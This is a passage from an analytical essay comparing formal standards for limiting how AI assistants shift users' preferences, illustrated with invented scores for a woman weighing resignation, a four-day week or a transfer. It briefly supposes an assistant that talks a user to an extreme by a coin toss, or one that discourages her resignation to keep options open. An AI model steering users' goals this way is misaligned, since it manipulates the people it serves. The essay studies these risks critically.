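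Under this formula, a lasting change keeps using up the budget, so a shift of one point that lasts 20 turns uses 20, while a shift of five points that wears off after two turns uses only 10. Teaching someone something useful could therefore use more of the budget than a brief burst of pressure. δ_max limits the distance from the baseline, although *Constructive Alignment* describes it as a limit on the speed of change. A jump of three points in one turn would be allowed in the example above.

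Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose the woman would stay at 5 without the assistant, on a scale from 0 (a transfer) to 10 (a four-day week). An assistant that tossed a coin and then talked her all the way to one end would leave her at 0 or 10. The average would still be 5, so the measured gap would be zero. Comparing the full range of possible results would fix this. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does so by including any change in the probabilities of the paths that a person's standards might take.

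The formula also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so it would treat Diana's exercise and Bob's conspiracy theories alike. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline, distance and limits to designers. It suggests the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It also accepts that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

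### What every possible goal would permit

Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability doesn't set a budget, but any goal the user might form can veto a policy. In symbols, a policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of someone in cognitive state θ. Some invented scores for the woman with the resignation letter show how this works:

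| Assistant's action | If she wants to resign | If she wants a four-day week | If she wants a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warn her about the bonus | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Set out all the options | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Argue for a four-day week | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Arguing for a four-day week fails the test because she would prefer silence if she wanted to resign. The other actions pass. Carroll and colleagues then rule out any policy if another passing policy is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. This removes doing nothing. The warning and the full list of options remain because each is better than the other by at least one standard.

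Doing nothing always passes the initial test, because it can't be worse than itself, and sometimes it is the only option that passes, as with Bob and Diana. If the woman who wants to resign would find both the warning and the list irritating and score them 2, the test rules out both. Each additional goal she might form can rule out more actions but can't allow new ones. So the test tends to become stricter as a person's goals become more open, which is when people are most likely to want help.

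Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should consider whether to build the AI system at all. This advice is sensible for a system that influences millions of people without being asked, but less convincing when someone has asked for help, because the veto may come from a goal the person is very unlikely to form.

### Keeping options open

An assistant could also try to protect the user's range of options. The economist David Kreps explained in 1979 why someone might want this. In his model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Kreps considered people who never prefer a smaller menu to one that contains it and who meet one further condition. He proved that they choose menus as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued each menu by the best item on it for each taste they might have.

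Take the same invented scores as before for the woman's two possible goals: 9 for a four-day week and 5 for a transfer with one, 4 and 7 with the other. If she is equally likely to form either, the menus have these values:

- Only a four-day week: (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5
- Only a transfer: (5 + 7) / 2 = 6
- Both: (9 + 7) / 2 = 8

Doubling the scores for one goal can change which option ranks higher on its own, but it can't make either option alone worth more than both together. The advice to keep both open therefore doesn't require scoring her possible goals on a common scale.

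Kreps's model doesn't cover what the woman should pick when she has to decide. It also doesn't fit Alice, who wanted fewer options because she expected to be tempted by fast food. The assistant may affect which taste the woman develops, but in the model, no one can control this.

Sugden goes further and doesn't require people to have coherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he argues that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they might want, even if they want different things at different times. If a woman wants a letter at ten o'clock but a four-day week by eleven, it is enough that she can get either, and she doesn't have to explain which she really prefers.

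This suits people who are still making up their minds, but a conversation can steer someone without removing any opportunities. The woman could ask her employer for a transfer whether or not the assistant mentions one, but the opportunity does her little good if she never thinks of it. An assistant therefore has to consider which options she knows about as well as which ones she has.

Computer scientists have tried to measure how much control a person has. Their measure, *empowerment*, is how strongly the person's actions can influence which future states they reach. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can reach four outcomes has two bits, and someone who can reach only one has none. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used this measure to build assistants that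 help people without first inferring their goal, for example when landing a simulated spacecraft.

The measure counts outcomes whether or not they matter. If the woman can resign or ask for a four-day week, adding a transfer raises her empowerment from 1 bit to about 1.6. Letting her send either of the original two messages in any of 16 fonts instead raises it to 5 bits. An assistant that maximised this number might discourage her from resigning after she had made up her mind, because leaving would close off other options. *Constructive Alignment* avoids part of this problem by giving empowerment more weight only when the user's preferences are uncertain. It adds that an assistant has to protect people's ability to revise their beliefs and preferences, but gives no formula for measuring that ability.

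### Problems with judging the process

Any rule about process contains values. Someone has to decide which options to list, which facts are important enough to mention and how to present them. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein report in *Making Better Decisions* that even the format of a number can matter, since what people will pay for a bet depends on whether they see the odds as an awkward fraction, such as 108/130, or as a decimal.

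Gregory and colleagues accept that every method of eliciting values affects those values, but reply that theirs leaves an explicit record that other people can examine. That record matters because their proposal lets the analyst go back to groups that disagree after the calculation and explore whether small changes to their scores would bring the totals closer together. This might help to settle a lawsuit, but it also pushes people towards agreement, which the final figure alone would not show.

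A record helps critics more than it helps the user during the conversation. The investors in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed that the advice was personalised, but it still changed their rankings. A transcript also doesn't list the options the assistant left out, so a reviewer has to know them already.

A better defence is that people can often agree on a process without agreeing on a goal. Whether the woman ends up wanting a transfer or a four-day week, she would probably want to have heard about both and to have been told nothing false. Not everyone would agree on the process, since some people want a friend's blunt recommendation and some find it repugnant to put numbers on things they care about. An assistant can change its approach for them, but it needs a default until they tell it what they prefer.

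Only some process rules need a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is hard to define doing nothing in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where it is especially hard. Without a baseline, developers can't calculate bounded influence or apply the test of unambiguous desirability. But they can still require an assistant to mention transfers or avoid false claims.

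A good process also takes time. In trials of medical decision aids, consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average when patients used the aid with their clinician, and showed no clear difference when patients used it beforehand. An extra 1.5 minutes is short for a decision about surgery but long for choosing the color of a heading. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that requirements should grow with how much influence an AI system has. They should also depend on how important the decision is and how easily the user could reverse it.

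Finally, a sound process can end badly. A patient might understand an operation, choose it for good reasons and suffer a rare complication. One such result doesn't show that the process was bad, but repeated bad results would be evidence against it, and the medical trials do little to rule them out. Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret between people who used decision aids and people who received usual care. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, notes that none of the trials measured preference-linked health outcomes, so they can't show whether patients later got the results they had cared about.

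A fair conversation can also produce a goal that would harm someone else. If the woman decided, after careful thought, to forge a doctor's note to get her hours reduced, the care she took would not be a reason to help her. A process standard therefore needs separate limits on what an assistant will do.

### One reply, rewritten

When the woman asked how shorter hours would work, the assistant could simply have explained how to ask for a four-day week. Under a process standard, it might reply like this:

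> Your employer would have to agree, and I can help you ask. But you came here for a resignation letter, and we're discussing shorter hours because I brought them up, so here are some options to compare. A four-day week would give you an extra day to rest and keep you with your colleagues. You'd probably earn about a fifth less, and you might end up doing five days' work in four. A transfer could keep you on full pay and might help if this role is the problem, but you'd leave your team and have to learn a new job. A month of unpaid leave would give you a proper break, but the job would be the same when you came back. Resigning would get you out of this job for good. You'd lose the income until you found another job, and you may want to check whether your contract lets your employer reclaim any bonus. Is there anything else that matters to you, or another option you'd like to add? Your letter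 is still in the draft above if you'd rather send that.

In the second sentence, the assistant tells her how her goal has changed and what prompted the change, so she can object if the conversation has drifted. Each option comes with something she would have to give up, as did the choices that helped Hoeffler and Ariely's students settle their preferences. The closing question lets her add what the assistant missed, much as Gregory and colleagues ask the people affected to list what they value.

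The reply still influences her by putting the four-day week first and leaving out a lighter workload with the same hours, which might suit her better than anything listed. Developers could shuffle the order of the options for similar users and compare what those users end up wanting. If most chose whatever came first, the developers might have the assistant ask users what matters to them before it lists any options.

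She may also not want the comparison. If she says she has already thought about transfers and just wants to know how to ask for Fridays off, the assistant should tell her how.
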